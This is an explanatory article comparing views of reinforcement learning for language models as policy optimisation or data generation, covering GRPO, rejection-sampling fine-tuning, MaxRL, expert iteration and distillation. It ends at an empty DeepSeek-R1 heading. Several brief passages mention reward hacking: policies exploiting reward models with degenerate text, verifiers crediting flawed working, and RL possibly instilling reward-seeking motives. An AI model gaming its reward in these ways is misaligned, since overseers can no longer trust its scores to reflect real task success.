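# Is reinforcement learning a way of training AI models or mainly a way of generating their training data?

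## What is the disagreement about?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries something, receives a score, and changes so that it scores higher next time. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, run RL late in training, once the model can already write. In 2016 the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared machine intelligence to a cake on which RL was only the cherry, as Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. RL's role has since grown a good deal. In *Lecture 3* of the course that goes with the book, Lambert calls it "the load-bearing step" in training the most capable models.

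The dispute is about why RL helps. An RL run produces a changed model and a large set of scored attempts at tasks. On the policy-optimisation view, the gain comes from how RL changes the model, by pushing its behaviour towards whatever scores well. On the data-generation view, the gain comes from the scored attempts, and ordinary training on them as examples could produce much the same model. The answer affects whether a laboratory can do without RL's expensive training setup and how easily a rival can copy the result.

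### From predicting text to reinforcement learning

Training begins with pretraining. The developer takes a huge body of text, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters $\theta$, so that the model gives a higher probability to each token in the light of the tokens before it. In the notation of a recent survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), pretraining maximises the average over the corpus of

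$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. Every token in the text supplies a small correction.

A pretrained model can continue a document, but it may answer a question with more questions, because questions in documents are often followed by other questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by training the model on good answers to sample prompts, written by people or other models. The developer raises the probability of those answers, using the same kind of objective as in pretraining. According to Lambert, the recipe in use when ChatGPT appeared had about 10,000 such examples.

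RL comes next. The policy, a term older than language models, is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. The base model is the model before the RL under discussion, even if it has already been through SFT.

### One problem, eight attempts

Lambert's textbook gives the example question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?", to which the answer is 77. In an RL run, the model attempts the problem several times, say eight, and the attempts differ because it picks each token partly at random. One complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer, is called a trajectory or rollout. Suppose two of the eight attempts end in 77, one gets 78 by counting 1 as a prime, one gets 58 by leaving out 19, and the other four each make a different mistake.

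A verifier, a program that checks answers, then extracts the final number from each trajectory and compares it with 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. This verifier doesn't check the working, so a trajectory in which two mistakes cancel out also gets a 1.

Last comes the update. A policy-gradient method raises or lowers the probability of each sampled trajectory according to its reward. Most such methods first subtract a baseline, usually the average reward for the same prompt, and what is left is the advantage: how much better this attempt did than the model's usual attempt. The commonest method for training on checkable problems is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which also divides by the spread of the rewards:

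$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

With two successes in eight attempts, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training program then changes the parameters so that the tokens in the two correct attempts become more likely and those in the six wrong ones less likely. The updated model makes new attempts at this problem and others, and the process repeats, often for hundreds of steps.

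Someone who doesn't want to run RL could use the same eight attempts by keeping the two correct trajectories, discarding the other six, and running SFT on the two they kept. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), a simple illustration of the data-generation view. The sampling and scoring are exactly as before, and only the last step differs.

Chaudhry (2026) points out in *Is It RL or Data?* that GRPO also filters its data. If all eight attempts at a problem succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it, whereas RFT would keep all eight as examples. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing under either method. GRPO therefore in effect trains on problems of medium difficulty, and part of its apparent strength could come from that choice of problems.

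The methods also differ in which version of the model generates their attempts. GRPO uses on-policy data, meaning trajectories from the current model. The simplest form of RFT samples one batch from the base model and trains on it for several passes. By the end, the batch is off-policy because an older version of the model generated it. RFT doesn't require this, and a developer can sample a new batch every round.

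Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. A model that solves the primes problem a quarter of the time has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@8 of about 90%. If training raises pass@1 but doesn't change pass@k at large k, the model has become more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve.

### Where the reward comes from

No program can check an answer to "explain the concept of opportunity cost". For prompts like this, developers collect preference data, which records which of two or more outputs a person or a model judged better. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first ChatGPT. The version with a verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It suits mathematics and also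 code, where the verifier can run tests.

The same policy-gradient algorithms work with both reward models and verifiers, as Lambert stresses, but the two kinds of reward fail in different ways. A reward model only approximates human preferences, so with enough training a policy learns to produce degenerate or repetitive text that still scores well. Developers limit this by penalizing the policy for drifting too far from the starting model. With a verifier, they often weaken or drop the penalty because checking whether an answer is correct leaves less to exploit.

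Learning from preferences also provides one of the better arguments for the data-generation view. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) observe that a reward model can't contain more information than the comparisons it was trained on, and that sampling from the policy creates no new information about what people prefer. It would therefore seem enough to train the policy directly on the comparisons. Simpler methods do this, but they perform worse than RL in most published studies that compare the two, and Swamy and colleagues set out to explain why.

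### Three claims under one name

The claim that RL is "just a way of making data" can mean any of three things. They need separate names because evidence for one often provides little support for the others.

The equivalence claim holds that the RL update is mathematically a form of supervised learning. It predates the current argument. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, described many RL algorithms as alternating between finding "good data" and imitating it. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, applied the idea to language models. They argue that when a verifier marks whole answers right or wrong, and the method spreads the credit evenly over the tokens, GRPO reduces to repeated SFT on filtered samples. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, study a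 basic policy-gradient method that draws new samples only periodically. They interpret the updates between draws as fitting the model to a fixed, reward-weighted set of attempts.

Defenders of policy optimisation can accept nearly all of this and draw the opposite conclusion, that the supervised method is a rough version of RL. According to Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, SFT on filtered data optimises a loose lower bound on the RL objective, and reweighting the examples tightens the bound. The word "supervised" is also not a perfect fit, because the version that Samineni and colleagues match to GRPO trains on wrong answers too, making them less likely, and few people would recognise that as learning from examples.

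The substitution claim predicts that supervised training on the same trajectories would work as well as RL. The opposing claim is that the RL objective contributes something the data can't provide alone. Beren Millidge (2026) argues for the opposing claim in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, writing, "We know it isn't the data." Pretraining and SFT get a training signal from every token, while RL may get a single number from a rollout of hundreds of thousands of tokens. By that count, SFT on a model's own successes should easily beat RL, but Millidge reports that it does worse in practice. The proposed explanation is that SFT mostly trains the model to reproduce incidental wording, while the RL signal depends only on whether the attempt succeeded.

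The primes example shows how this could work. Suppose all eight attempts open with the same sentence. Under GRPO, that sentence gets two pushes up of 1.73 and six pushes down of 0.58, which cancel (setting aside any adjustment for length). Under RFT, it gets two pushes up and none down, even though it had no effect on the answer. Millidge labels the essay speculative and runs no experiment in it, so the essay is better evidence of what the view is than of whether it is right.

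An experiment needs to define "the same trajectories", and the two sides can easily mean different things by the phrase. It could mean one batch from the base model, a new batch from the improving model each round, or the outputs of a finished RL run. SFT might fail with the first and succeed with the second. Samineni and colleagues defend a version with fresh samples. In Chaudhry's main comparison, RFT gets a single batch from the base model, with the same prompts and verifier as GRPO. In a smaller comparison, RFT can resample.

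Chaudhry also specified in advance which results would count against each side. If RFT recovered much of GRPO's lead when trained only on problems the base model sometimes solves, RL's edge would be "mostly an expensive data-selection mechanism". If GRPO still beat RFT trained this way by more than the variation between runs, the rest of the lead would have to come from something RFT lacks, such as learning from failures.

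The pipeline claim is that, in practice, developers get most of their value from RL by using its outputs as training data. In January 2025 the pseudonymous writer gwern (2025) wrote that "much of the point of a model like o1 is not to deploy it", referring to OpenAI's first reasoning model. He argued that every problem o1 solved became a training example for a successor. Training one model on the outputs or output probabilities of another is called distillation. DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known model whose developers used RL checkpoints this way. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for robots and other physical agents whose developers ran RL and sampled verified reasoning from the resulting policy. They then discarded the RL weights and trained the original pretraining checkpoint on those samples, before a second round of RL.

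The other side claims that the trained policy is what is valuable, and that its outputs are worth copying only because RL made the policy good. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, said something close to this in the discussion under his essay *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026). Byrnes wrote that companies distil a stronger reasoning model whenever they can, since this takes far less compute than RL, but that nobody can advance the state of the art that way, so somebody has to run RL first. The pipeline claim can therefore be true while the substitution claim is false. Even if many developers reuse RL outputs, that doesn't show whether they could have done without the RL update.

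### What each view predicts

The table states strong forms of both views. Chaudhry registered predictions for the first row. The other rows mostly follow from the positions themselves, and many people who lean toward one view would dispute an entry listed under it.

| Question | Data-generation view | Policy-optimisation view |
|---|---|---|
| Do SFT and RL on the same data end up level? | Roughly, if both are well tuned | No, RL stays ahead because it also uses failures and relative scores |
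| Does distillation copy the gain? | Nearly all of it | Much of it, but the student doesn't pass the teacher |
| Why do a model's own samples help? | They make good examples, for SFT as much as for RL | The update is accurate only for attempts the current model would make |
| Does RL add abilities beyond the base model? | Few, since it can only keep what sampling finds | It can, given enough optimisation |
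| How much does the algorithm matter? | Little, next to the tasks and the verifier | A lot |
| What motives does the trained model have? | Those that SFT on the same transcripts would give it | Possibly new ones, such as seeking reward for its own sake |

Several observations cited in this debate fit both columns. A model that never solves a problem gets nothing from either RL or RFT, so both views imply that RL needs a capable base model. Millidge says this explicitly and adds that RL can move a model only a short way from where it starts, which is in tension with the policy-optimisation entry on new abilities. Both views also imply that distillation should help, but they differ on how much of the teacher's gain the student should pick up. A faulty verifier harms both methods, because the wrong answers it passes enter both the RFT dataset and the RL update.

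A less obvious point of agreement is the value of a model's own samples. Jason Wei, in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, argues that imitation is a useful start but that "beating the teacher" takes on-policy RL, because a model's strengths differ from those of the people it copies. His argument seems to favour seeing RL purely as policy optimisation, but Samineni and colleagues, who think GRPO is filtered SFT, also attribute RL's value to on-policy exploration, together with the filtering of outcomes. An experiment in which fresh samples beat human-written solutions therefore fits both views. To distinguish them, the experiment would also have to train a model on the fresh samples with SFT.

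Samineni and colleagues probably express the data-generation view for language models most clearly, and gwern was an early proponent of the pipeline claim. Millidge and Wei oppose the data-generation view. Many researchers accept parts of both positions. Lambert writes in his textbook that RL methods "continue to win out" over simpler alternatives, but also that the largest factor in RLHF's success is the data that goes into it. Byrnes thinks that imitation supplies most of what a language model knows, and that RL makes a small change that companies find worth a great deal of compute. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, RL from a reward model and direct training on the comparisons produce the same policy. They argue that RL does better in practice on problems where checking an answer is easier than producing one.

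## Is the RL update just supervised learning on weighted examples?

The RL update is equivalent to supervised learning on weighted examples when the model makes a single update on attempts it has just made. This follows from a line of calculus, and a defender of policy optimisation can accept it without changing their position. The disagreement begins with the second update on the same attempts, because they were made by the model as it was before the first update.

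### The derivation

Write $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces the trajectory $\tau$, and $R(\tau)$ for that trajectory's reward. The aim of RL is a high average reward:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau).$$

The gradient, written $\nabla$, is the direction in which to move the parameters so that a quantity rises fastest. For $J$ it is $\sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(\tau)$, a sum over every text the model could write, which is far too many to add up. The way round this is the rule for differentiating a logarithm:

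$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\nabla \pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_\theta(\tau)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla \pi_\theta(\tau) = \pi_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tau).$$

Putting this into the sum gives the policy gradient:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own attempts, so a training program can estimate it by sampling some of them. This method is called REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992.

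SFT on an example $\tau^*$ moves the parameters along $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tau^*)$. If a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0, REINFORCE sums these same terms over only the correct attempts. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) describe most RL on language models as supervised learning, except that the model being trained generates the examples.

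Subtracting a baseline $b$ gives wrong attempts a negative weight. That looks like a departure from supervised learning, but on average it changes nothing, because the probabilities of all trajectories always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big] = b\,\nabla \sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

The baseline makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average direction. (When the baseline is the group's own average, the typical step is also slightly shorter, 7/8 as long for eight attempts.) Given enough fresh attempts, an update on the successes alone therefore goes in the same direction as one that also uses the failures. So the popular argument that RL works better because it also learns from failures can't be quite right when the attempts are fresh.

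"Enough" may be a lot, though. In the primes example, GRPO's updates that make the shared opening sentence more or less likely cancel within one batch. Under RFT, the updates cancel only over many batches, as successful attempts with other openings make that sentence less likely. A developer who reuses a single batch never gets this cancellation, so the model learns to use the sentence.

### Optimising the data as well as the policy

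The policy gradient needs attempts from the current model. Eysenbach and colleagues start from a bound that allows attempts from any distribution $q(\tau)$, and treat $q$ as something to optimise too. They take the logarithm of the average reward, rewrite it as an average over $q$, and use the fact that the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms:

$$\log J(\theta) = \log \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log R(\tau)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

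The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log(q/\pi_\theta)$ under $q$. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different.

A developer can increase the right-hand side by alternating between two steps, a procedure called expectation maximisation. One step holds $q$ fixed and updates the policy. The only term that depends on the policy is $\mathbb{E}_q[\log \pi_\theta(\tau)]$, which is the SFT objective on data from $q$. The other step holds the policy fixed and finds the best $q$, which has high expected reward while staying close to the current policy.

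In the data step with pass/fail rewards, $q$ must leave out every failure, because the logarithm of a zero reward is minus infinity. Of the distributions that do this, the closest to the policy is the policy with its failures removed. Drawing from that distribution is rejection sampling. If the model solves the primes problem a quarter of the time, $q$ makes each correct trajectory four times as likely as the policy does. The KL divergence is then $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, and the bound exactly equals the log of the success rate, $\log 0.25$.

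RFT is therefore an RL algorithm, provided the developer samples again from the updated model each round. RFT on a single batch from the base model repeats the first round of that algorithm on data that goes stale as the model changes. If the model could fit $q$ perfectly, one round would be enough, because the model would then produce only correct trajectories. A real model is trained on only a few sampled successes and uses the same parameters for thousands of prompts, so developers need many rounds. Eysenbach and colleagues warn that supervised learning in a loop may be less stable than supervised learning on a fixed dataset, and they say the hard part of RL is getting good data.

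A related bound in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* shows how quickly a fixed dataset goes stale. Qin and Springenberg suppose that the trajectories came from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The average reward of the current policy is then

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}\,R(\tau)\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[R(\tau)\log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big] + \text{constant},$$

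which follows from $x \geq 1 + \log x$ with the ratio of probabilities as $x$. With pass/fail rewards, the right-hand side is SFT on the trajectories that passed.

When training starts from the reference policy, every ratio is 1. Both sides are then equal and have the same slope, so the first SFT step is a policy-gradient step. If a correct trajectory becomes four times as likely after some updates, its ratio is 4, while $1 + \log 4$ is 2.39. The true policy gradient now gives that trajectory a weight of 4, but SFT still gives it 1.

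Qin and Springenberg's fix, importance-weighted SFT, multiplies each example by a ratio of this kind as training proceeds. Using the full ratios would be exact, but they are erratic because each is a product over all the tokens in a trajectory. The method therefore limits the weights. A model trained this way scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 64.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and it beat ordinary SFT on the same data. Reweighting can recover some of what plain SFT loses, without any new attempts. The argument is cleanest when an earlier version of the model wrote the data. For data from elsewhere, Qin and Springenberg suggest first training a stand-in reference model to imitate the whole dataset.

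### How much each prompt counts

Let $p$ be the model's chance of success on a given prompt. With pass/fail rewards, the average reward on that prompt is $p$, so adding up the gradients of the correct attempts and dividing by the number of all attempts gives an estimate of $\nabla p$.

Dividing by the number of correct attempts instead gives a different objective. The average over correct attempts alone is

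$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tau) \mid \tau \text{ correct}\big] = \frac{\nabla p}{p} = \nabla \log p,$$

which points the same way but is $1/p$ times as large. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which for a large group is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so its gradient is $\nabla p / \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Davis and Recht identify this as the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, a function nobody would have thought to write down as a training goal.

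The table gives the factor that multiplies $\nabla p$ for a fairly easy prompt and a hard one. The last two columns use Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups, with eight attempts per prompt.

| Update | Objective (large group) | Large group, $p=0.25$ | Large group, $p=0.02$ | Eight attempts, $p=0.25$ | Eight attempts, $p=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts, divided by all attempts | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
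| GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 2.31 | 7.14 | 2.03 | 2.57 |
| Correct attempts, divided by correct attempts | $\log p$ | 4 | 50 | 3.60 | 7.46 |

The factors matter because $\nabla p$ is small on hard prompts. If a single parameter sets the model's log-odds of success, then $\nabla p = p(1-p)$, and the plain RL update is almost ten times as large on the easy prompt as on the hard one. With large groups, GRPO reduces that ratio to about three, and under the $\log p$ objective the hard prompt gets the larger update.

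With eight attempts, the differences shrink considerably. A prompt with $p = 0.02$ produces no success in 85% of groups, where no weighting can help. *ANCORA* (2026), which uses the $\log p$ objective to train a model on problems it generates, expresses this as the factor $1/p$ multiplied by the chance of at least one success. For the hard prompt, this reduces the factor from 50 to 7.46.

RFT belongs in the top row if the developer pools every correct attempt, because the easy prompt then supplies two examples per eight attempts on average and the hard prompt 0.16. It belongs in the bottom row if the developer keeps one correct attempt for each prompt that the model solved at all. Two experiments that compare "RFT" with GRPO may therefore be testing different objectives.

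Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these versions to plain $p$. With one prompt, every version has the same solution, and a flexible enough model would end up always correct under any of them. The versions differ in how they trade prompts off against each other during training.

### Maximum likelihood RL

Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, do prefer one. Supervised learning normally maximises the log-probability of the right answer, so they argue that the natural goal on checkable problems is $\log p$, and that developers settle for $p$ only because sampling stands between the parameters and the verdict. Their method, MaxRL, rests on the expansion

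$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\, \text{pass@}k.$$

Ordinary RL keeps only the first term, pass@1. The later terms add weight to rare successes. With $N$ attempts per prompt, averaging over the correct attempts gives an unbiased estimate of the first $N$ terms, so extra attempts bring the objective itself closer to $\log p$, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce noise. *RL2ML* (2026) builds further objectives between ordinary RL and maximum likelihood that can also be estimated without bias from a finite group of attempts.

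In code, MaxRL is a one-line change to the advantage, which becomes the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the mean. For eight attempts of which two are correct, the weights are:

| Method | Each of the two correct attempts | Each of the six wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | 1 | 0 |
| REINFORCE with the group mean as baseline | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| MaxRL | +3 | −1 |

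The last three rows are multiples of one another. Within this prompt, all three methods move the model towards its average success and away from its average failure, and they differ only in the size of the move. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives that size for MaxRL as the number of attempts times $(1-p)$, which is 6 here. For GRPO it is 3.46. The same paper describes a method aimed directly at pass@k, which credits an attempt only if the group would have had no success without it. With that method, the model would learn nothing from these eight attempts, because removing either success leaves the other.

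Tajwar and colleagues compared MaxRL with supervised learning on ImageNet image classification, where both are possible. The classifier received a reward of 1 for naming the right category and 0 otherwise. With a thousand categories, an untrained classifier is right about once in a thousand guesses, so $1/p$ is around 1,000. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress even with 1,024 guesses per image, while MaxRL, given enough guesses, closely followed the standard supervised loss. On mathematics problems, a language model trained with MaxRL used its test-time attempts up to 20 times as efficiently as its GRPO counterpart, given a perfect verifier to pick out the correct ones.

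This result doesn't fully support either side. REINFORCE and MaxRL learn from the same kind of samples with the same rewards and differ only in how they weight them, so the update matters. But MaxRL, the better of the two, is also closer to supervised learning. Qin and Springenberg call SFT a loose approximation to RL, while Tajwar and colleagues call RL a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood. These statements are compatible because Qin and Springenberg consider a fixed dataset, and Tajwar and colleagues sample new attempts for every update.

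A second apparent conflict comes from *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which rewrites SFT on expert solutions as a policy gradient. The reward is 1 only if the model reproduces the expert's text exactly, and the weight is 1 divided by the model's probability of that text. The paper attributes SFT's poor generalisation to this weight. Its method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, cancels the weight by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability, so that training raises the probability itself rather than its logarithm. After training on 100,000 worked solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with SFT and to 31.6% with Dynamic Fine-Tuning. The gain over SFT was much smaller for LLaMA-3.2-3B, which averaged 3.2% with SFT and 4.7% with Dynamic Fine-Tuning.

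MaxRL does better by adding a factor of $1/p$ and Dynamic Fine-Tuning by removing one, probably because the two probabilities measure different things. In MaxRL, $p$ is the chance that the model produces any correct answer, so a low value marks a hard problem that deserves more weight. In SFT on someone else's solution, the probability is that of one particular wording. A low value often means only that the model would have phrased the step differently, in which case the extra weight trains it to copy style.

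### Filtered fine-tuning against GRPO

Samineni and colleagues argue for the equivalence from the structure of the problem. In RL generally, an agent moves through states, and an action can have consequences that the agent meets much later. When a language model writes an answer, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token to it. If each answer gets one reward and the credit is spread evenly across its tokens, they argue, the problem is no longer sequential, because the model in effect makes a single choice, the whole answer, and is rewarded once for it.

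They then simplify the GRPO objective by dropping the penalty for drifting from a reference model and assuming that no probability has moved far enough to trigger GRPO's limit on updates. This leaves a sum of log-probability gradients, with one positive weight for the correct answers to a prompt and one negative weight for the wrong ones. Their supervised counterpart also samples from the current model and discards groups of answers that are all correct or all wrong, but it gives correct and wrong answers equal weight.

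They tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on Countdown, where the model must use arithmetic to reach a target number. The table shows some of the test accuracies in per cent.

| Model and task | Before training | GRPO | Filtered SFT, correct and wrong answers | Filtered SFT, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 0.1 | 55.9 | 55.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 22.7 | 78.2 | 76.4 | 75.0 |
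| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 35.8 | 62.0 | 63.1 | 57.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 0.1 | 37.7 | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 0.1 | 71.4 | 65.9 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown | 0.0 | 56.0 | 54.9 | 56.9 |

Samineni and colleagues call the two-sided version comparable to GRPO, and on GSM8K it is, but GSM8K may not be a demanding test. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct scored 0.07% on it before training and over 80% afterwards with every method they tried. A mathematics model that fails nearly every grade-school problem is probably putting its answers where the verifier doesn't check, and almost any training would fix that. Even training only on wrong answers, to make them less likely, brought the smallest Qwen model to 55.3% on GSM8K, though the same method scored zero on Countdown.

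The methods differ more on Countdown, but their ranking changes with model size. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO beat the two-sided version by 5.5 points and the correct-only version by almost 18. With the smaller Qwen model, the correct-only version beat GRPO by 6 points. The tables give a single score per setting and no spread between runs, so some of these differences could be luck.

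The supervised method in this experiment is itself a policy gradient. Its weights of +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones equal $2(R - \tfrac{1}{2})$, which makes it REINFORCE with a fixed baseline of one half and a doubled step. That baseline is cruder than GRPO's, so the method's good results suggest that GRPO's particular choice of weights isn't essential on these tasks. But they provide little evidence about SFT in the usual sense, which trains on positive examples from a fixed dataset.

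The more telling evidence is that wrong answers on Countdown grew much longer during training under both GRPO and two-sided filtered SFT. When filtered SFT used only correct answers, length stayed about level. GRPO divides an answer's advantage by its length, so a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 receives a penalty of 0.0058 per token if it runs to 100 tokens and a tenth of that if it runs to 1,000. Samineni and colleagues conclude that the growth in output length, which DeepSeek presented as a sign of deeper reasoning, comes at least partly from this division.

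### After the first step

The argument so far that the two updates are equal assumes that the attempts come from the current model. Suppose training raises the model's success rate on the primes problem from two in eight to seven in eight. In a fresh group, GRPO then gives each correct attempt a weight of +0.38 and the single wrong one −2.65, so the mistake the model still makes is weighted most heavily. RFT on the original batch keeps training on the same two successes, and if it continued for long enough, the model would learn to reproduce them word for word.

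Negative weights also behave differently on old data. The proof that a baseline cancels out requires samples from the current policy, so on a stale batch the positive and negative updates no longer balance. Wrong attempts then become dangerous, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. Each time the model halves the probability of a wrong attempt, the objective improves by the same amount, so the optimiser can keep improving the objective forever by lowering the probability of text the model has already stopped writing. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the result as catastrophic failure of the model and gives a simple remedy, which is to drop the wrong attempts. That leaves reward-weighted SFT, whose objective has an upper limit, but the model stays close to its old data and needs new attempts sooner.

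Clipping is the usual way to keep the failed attempts and still take several steps on one batch. GRPO divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model sampled it, and stops pushing the probability further once this ratio leaves a set range, for example 0.8 to 1.2. If a token started at a probability of 0.10, GRPO stops raising it once it passes 0.12 in a correct attempt, and stops lowering it once it falls below 0.08 in a wrong one. SFT has no such limit and would keep raising the probability of the token in the correct attempt towards 1.

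Clipping has no effect at the first step, when every ratio is 1. The longer version of *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that clipped methods reduce to REINFORCE when training is fully on-policy, apart from GRPO's division by the standard deviation. So clipping does distinguish GRPO from SFT, but its purpose is to manage stale data. Measuring how much these differences affect accuracy requires controlled comparisons of GRPO and RFT.

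### Combining pieces of different attempts

All the methods above credit an action only for what followed it in the same attempt, a limitation that some other kinds of RL don't have.

Imagine five states, $s_1$ to $s_5$. Reaching $s_3$ earns a high reward, $s_4$ a medium one and $s_5$ a low one. The learner has made three attempts:

- from $s_2$ to $s_3$;
- from $s_1$ to $s_4$;
- from $s_1$ through $s_2$ to $s_5$.

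When whole attempts are compared, moving from $s_1$ to $s_4$ looks best, because the only attempt that went from $s_1$ to $s_2$ ended badly. REINFORCE and filtered SFT both favour $s_4$ until a new attempt happens to go from $s_1$ through $s_2$ to $s_3$. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, does better with the same data. It learns from the first attempt that $s_2$ can lead to a high reward, passes that value back to the move from $s_1$ to $s_2$, and finds a route the learner has never taken.

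Filtering or reweighting whole trajectories can't produce that route from those three records, because none of them contains it. This is the clearest case of an RL update that isn't supervised learning on weighted examples.

This applies less directly to language models. The state is the whole text so far, so two attempts that differ at the tenth token never share a state after that, even if both reach the same equation a page later. A table of values therefore couldn't combine parts of the two attempts. A learned value model might still treat the two positions as equivalent, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older policy-gradient method, trains one alongside the policy to help estimate advantages. In Samineni and colleagues' GSM8K tests, PPO showed no gain over GRPO, scoring 81.9% with DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct and 91.8% with Qwen3-8B, against 82.4% and 92.1% for GRPO. But short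 word problems offer few chances to splice one attempt onto another, so a value model could still help more on long tasks with many intermediate steps.

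## How do developers use RL to produce training data?

Developers often use a model trained with RL to generate examples of good answers, then use ordinary supervised learning to train another model, or a fresh copy of the same one, on those examples. The practice is older than chatbots, and its most famous early success was in board games.

### From board games to word problems

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Its neural network assigned a probability to each legal move in a position. A search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, used these probabilities to choose which continuations to explore, and over several hundred trials it concentrated on the moves that led to good positions. The final share of trials that went to each move was a better guide to strong play than the network's original probabilities. DeepMind trained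 the network to predict these shares and the winner of the game, which improved the next search.

AlphaZero is a standard example of RL, yet it trains its network on the search results with supervised learning, using the same kind of loss as SFT. The improvement comes from the search, which, like Q-learning, can find a route that no earlier attempt took.

Anthony, Tian and Barber published a similar loop in the same year under the name expert iteration. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) relates it to several methods for language models, most of which sample attempts and check them instead of searching. In the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR (2022), the model writes one solution per problem, and the developer fine-tunes it on the correct ones and repeats. When the model fails a problem, the developer gives it the right answer and asks for reasoning that leads there.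 When Singh and colleagues tried this, they got many more solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

Reinforced Self-Training, or ReST (2023), samples a large batch of outputs from a model and trains the model on it several times, each time raising the minimum reward an output needs to be kept. Singh and colleagues adapted it to pass/fail rewards, which need only one threshold, and their version, ReST-EM, implements the expectation-maximisation procedure from the previous section. They sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 models on them.

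They also kept at most ten solutions per problem. The cap keeps easy problems from dominating the dataset and moves the objective partway from the success rate $p$ towards $\log p$.

The larger model gained about six percentage points on each set of problems. On mathematics, repeated rounds worked a little better than one big one. Two ordinary rounds reached 41% and three reached 41.9%, while a single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%. On the smaller programming set, a second round lowered the test score, probably because the model had begun to memorise the training problems.

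In a different test, Singh and colleagues trained the smaller PaLM 2 model on solutions from the larger one, and it did better than when trained on its own. They suggest this was because the larger model had solved more of the problems. This method, called distillation, is how the practice became commercially important.

### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

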